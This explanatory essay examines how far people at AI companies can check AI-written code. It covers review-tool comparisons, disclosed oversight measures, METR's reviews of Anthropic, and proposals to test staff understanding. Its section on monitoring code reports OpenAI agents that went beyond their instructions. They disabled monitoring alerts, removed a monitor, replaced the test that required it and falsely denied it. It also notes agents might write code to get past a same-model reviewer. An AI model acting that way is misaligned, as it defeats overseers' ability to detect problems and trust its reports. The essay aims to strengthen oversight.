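Osmani's best evidence is a comparison of four AI review tools, which an engineer ran on 146 pull requests. Together the tools flagged 617 places in the code. Of these, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, about 6% by two, and none by all four. Osmani concludes that teams should check high-risk code with at least two reviewers that work differently from each other.

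The four tools clearly don't all flag the same problems, but this doesn't show that they have different blind spots. The comparison leaves out every fault that all four missed. Some of the disagreement may also come from false alarms, since two tools are unlikely to raise the same one. The comparison also doesn't compare the tools with the models that wrote the code.

When two tools find few of the same faults, many faults may remain. Suppose one tool finds 40 real faults and another finds 30, with only four in common. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 40 × 30 ÷ 4 = 300. Together, the tools found only 66 of those estimated 300 faults. This method assumes that the tools find faults independently. The true total is higher if they tend to miss the same faults, and lower if each specializes in a different kind.

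A reviewer can also do well on a test but miss most of an agent's real mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of slips, such as a reversed comparison, but only 10% of misunderstandings, such as applying a discount before tax when the law requires the opposite. If the company tests the reviewer with planted slips, it scores 80%. But the agent that wrote the code may have already corrected most of its own slips. If 80% of the remaining faults are misunderstandings, the reviewer catches only 24% of all the remaining faults.

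A company can measure how much a second AI reviewer helps on its own code. It collects 50 serious faults that experts found in agents' changes before any AI had reviewed them. It mixes those changes with sound ones and has two AI reviewers each check them all, one from the same model family as the agent that wrote the changes and one from a different family. If the first reviewer misses 30 of the 50 faults and the second catches 20 of those 30, using both is clearly worthwhile. If the second catches only two, the company needs a different kind of check for the other 28, such as tests based on an independent specification or a person who knows the region.

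## What AI companies disclose about human checks on AI-written work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build some of the most capable AI agents and use AI to write most of their own code. AI companies use some of their code to train new models or monitor their agents, so a mistake nobody can recognize could do more harm there than in an ordinary business. To find where nobody can check AI's work, these companies would need the same information as any other organization. They publish a lot about how much work AI does, less about how people review that work, and almost nothing about whether anyone understands it.

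### How much of the code AI writes

All three companies put the share at 75% or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most carefully defined figure. The other two figures come from executives' public statements, which Bodkin and colleagues cite.

| Company | AI share | What it covers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% (May 2026) | Lines merged into production code | The company, in an official publication |
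| OpenAI | 80% (2026) | The company's code | Greg Brockman, its president, in an interview |
| Google | 75% (2026) | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, in a keynote speech |

Google's is the only one of these figures that refers to human approval, and an approval can be silent.

Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. A map should cover that code too. A researcher may run a script once and delete it, but if the company trains a model differently because of the results, a mistake in the script could still matter years later.

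Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative, partly because its attribution system has gaps, so it should mark the remaining lines as unknown, not as human-written. Still, a company that can trace most of its production code to AI is better placed than most companies to start a map.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but human reviewers would still have to read all of those lines. If engineers spend as much time on review as before, each line gets an eighth as much review time, or a quarter if they spend twice as long.

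Much of the extra code may not matter. According to a guess in a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Outsiders can't tell whether the code people don't check is the unimportant part.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

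Anthropic reported that as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, a term from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. At this level, according to Bodkin and colleagues, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or higher.

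Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work. Suppose two researchers each ask Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down. One repeats the decisive experiment and can explain the cause. The other reads Claude's summary, finds it convincing and approves the fix. Claude led both tasks, but only the first researcher could have caught a wrong diagnosis.

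The 26% therefore doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's work is in blind spots. It is also an average. If the company's work were divided into ten regions of equal size, Claude might lead 26% of the work in each, or all the work in two and 7.5% in the other eight. Those two would be the first places to test people, but the published figure doesn't show whether such regions exist.

### Who reviews the code

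OpenAI has its own model review every pull request in its internal repositories. Trębacz describes the system in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk given for the company. The talk is undated but compares the reviewer with GPT-5, so it may be about a year old. Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge.

Either arrangement could also include human review. Anthropic wrote in its official account that human code review had become a bottleneck, which suggests that many changes still had to wait for a person to review them in May 2026.

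People have a smaller role in a later description. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, a senior Anthropic employee who created Claude Code, posted a guide on X called "Steps of AI Adoption" and placed Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues summarize the guide, teams at step 3 rely on automatic reviews and on controlling what goes into the agents, and people manage by exception. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Neither step includes a check that people understand the work. Despite Cherny's seniority, the guide is not company policy.

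Managing by exception means stepping in only when something looks wrong. This works if a fault triggers an alarm or someone can recognize it. In Ginac's payment example, the tests passed and the approvals were in order, so nothing looked wrong until customers complained.

Some employees have said that they no longer read much code. These are personal statements:

- Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "barely" looking at raw code, and warned that researchers are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of research that models drive.
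- An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of a model to read what the first one produced. One or one and a half model generations earlier, roon thought, people were still reading the code.
- An unnamed Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic published the remark but noted that such quotations reflect individual views.

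Three people are too few to show how common this is, and researchers may be skipping only the least important code. They can also understand a system by running experiments on it instead of reading its code. But Selsam added that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". If a model also runs the experiments and summarizes the results, a researcher who doesn't read the code has few independent ways to check it.

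### The case for automated review

The companies' main argument is that AI has to do some of the checking because human attention isn't growing as fast as AI's ability to write code. Trębacz says that people will lose reliable control unless their ability to verify code grows at the same rate.

They also argue that AI reviewers catch faults that people miss. Anthropic estimates, as described in the previous section, that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Trębacz recalls that, more than once, a comment from the AI reviewer looked wrong but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation.

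OpenAI's code-review model can search the whole repository and use tools, which improved its performance. The company also trained it to find the problems developers would want to fix, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. About 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

That figure doesn't show how many faults the reviewer misses. Trębacz explains that the reviewer should comment only if the expected benefit outweighs the time spent checking the comment and the harm it would do if wrong. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 serious faults. On a strict setting, the reviewer makes 30 comments, of which 27 are right, and misses 23 faults. On a loose setting, it makes 400 comments, of which 45 are right, and misses five. Developers would probably prefer the strict setting, even though it misses nearly half the faults, because the loose one produces 355 false alarms.

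OpenAI also tracks how often developers act on the comments and how often they leave a reported problem unfixed. These measures have the same limitation, because they cover only what the reviewer reported.

Trębacz acknowledges other risks. Some people at OpenAI have started to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe to release. The reviewer is also part of the same model as the agent that writes the code, so the agent might write code in a way that gets past the reviewer. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer's comments found it hard to judge comments on code they weren't responsible for. That is a problem in a blind spot, where nobody on staff may be able to tell a useful comment from a mistaken one.

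The companies' evidence supports having a model read every change, but it doesn't answer Bodkin and colleagues' objection that AI review can't yet replace human understanding.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their use of AI than most companies do. This table is based mainly on Bodkin and colleagues' survey of what they report:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
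|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Output per person | Output per person and speed of experiments |
| AI's role | Share of work that Claude leads | Use of coding agents, by researcher and type of task |
| Interventions | How often people correct or take over from agents | Interventions needed, by length of task |
| Monitoring | How the company monitors internal use of its models | Reports on agents' misbehavior |
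| Depth of human review in each region | Not published | Not published |
| Quality of documentation | Not published | Not published |
| Human understanding of agents' work | Not published | Not published |

Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes a measure of human understanding. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold on any published measure at which it would limit its use of agents.

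The intervention rate comes closest to measuring human checks, but like the clerks' override rate for tax codes, it can fall either because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because people notice fewer of them. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, and concludes that Claude writes code that works. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10% of sessions and people notice 80% of the time, so they intervene in 8% of sessions. Interventions would fall to about 3% if the agent improved and went wrong in only 4% of sessions, or if it didn't improve but people noticed only 30% of its mistakes.

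In Anthropic's second measure, another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A rise that large probably reflects real improvement. But a session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, and the judge may miss a mistake that the user also missed.

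The companies already have much of the data needed for a better measure. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using records of conversations between staff and agents to measure how precisely people specify what they want, how often they question an agent's work, how long they spend inspecting it, and how accurate the documentation is. They would combine these measures with ordinary review records. Most of the measures are untested, but a company could calculate them for each region and use them to decide where to test people.

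An AI company could also survey or interview its staff, asking them to explain parts of the systems they are responsible for. Anthropic (2025) ran a similar exercise in August 2025, surveying 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 people about how AI was changing their work.

Such a test would be useful in a case that Anthropic presents as a success. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic notes that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind at once. The drop in errors is strong evidence that the fixes worked, but it doesn't show whether anyone can now explain the changed code or whether the fixes caused a less visible problem elsewhere.

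### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw more of Anthropic than its public documents show when it reviewed parts of the *Risk Report* (2026) that the company published in August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report raised the company's estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

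On October 20, METR published its assessment of that estimate, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

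They had read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So an outsider who relied on published documents would probably have been too optimistic about at least one part of Anthropic's oversight.

The low estimate may not last if it rests mainly on the model's inability to do much harm. That protection weakens as models improve, and the company has to depend more on its monitoring and on people who can recognize bad work.

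This review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

METR had much more access for two reports published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. METR drew on internal data and interviews with staff,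 according to a summary by Globaia.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see. They would also have to trust the evaluators' judgment if Anthropic mapped where no human at the company can check AI-produced work and only evaluators saw the details.

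### Why monitoring code should come first

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehavior while doing routine engineering work. Both took ordinary instructions as permission. One stopped alerts from reaching people, and the other removed a monitor and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

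Zorz (2026) explains in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for all internal use of its coding agent. The company expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, but nothing automatically stopped either agent. The agent that removed the monitor also replaced the test that required it, so a passing test would have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

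The August commentary says Anthropic disclosed that a problem with a safety classifier for chemical and biological risks had gone unnoticed for 11 months. Agents may have had nothing to do with the problem, but it shows that a safeguard can fail for months without anyone noticing.

An AI company should therefore map its monitoring code first, because a fault in a monitor can hide problems in every region it covers, while a fault in most other code eventually causes a visible problem. On the severity scale from the subscription company's map, monitoring code should score 5 even if it rarely causes an outage.

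The company can start by listing the code and settings that determine what it monitors and who receives the alerts, along with the tests that protect them. It then needs people who can check each part, and it can test those people with harmless changes, including some that would weaken a monitor. It should also send regular test alerts to confirm that alerts reach a person. Asking an agent whether the monitoring still works isn't enough, given the false denial at OpenAI.

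OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work its agents run, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. Zorz doesn't mention a requirement that a person be able to explain each case without AI help. If OpenAI added one, the list of safety cases would begin to map where no one at the company can check the agents' work.

### Whether outside evaluators could test staff

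Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their role, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. OpenAI published its own commitment the same month.

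Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work. But the access should be enough for such a test. An evaluator who can see the code, the review records and the agents' logs can prepare the questions, and METR has already interviewed Anthropic's staff about how AI affects their research. For a comprehension audit, evaluators would also need the right to choose the work, call a meeting at short notice and report the result. If a failed audit is to stop a release, the company has to agree to that in advance.

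Existing standards wouldn't fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether management processes exist, not what staff know. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, covers access to AI systems, data and documents but doesn't require access to the people who built them. Under the closest proposal, a set of assurance levels by Miles Brundage and others, auditors who spend months at a company may interview staff about how its processes work in practice. These auditors could ask staff to explain their code, though the proposal doesn't call for it.

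SE Gyges doubts that embedded evaluators can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also give METR access to their models and let it use them for free.

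These are good reasons not to rely on METR alone, especially for a decision to stop a release. They matter less for finding blind spots. METR published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring even though the company could have blocked it, and anyone with access could verify many of the test results by running the code.

Google's position is harder to judge. It took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but the pilot assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, which is a different question from whether people can check the agents' work.

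An AI company could disclose a lot about its blind spots without revealing how it trains its models. For example, it could report that its monitoring system has 40 components, and that 31 of them each have at least two people who have passed a test on that component, six have only one, and three have none. An embedded evaluator could confirm the numbers by repeating a few of the tests, chosen at random. Outsiders would learn far more from these numbers than from the share of code that AI writes, and competitors would learn almost nothing useful.
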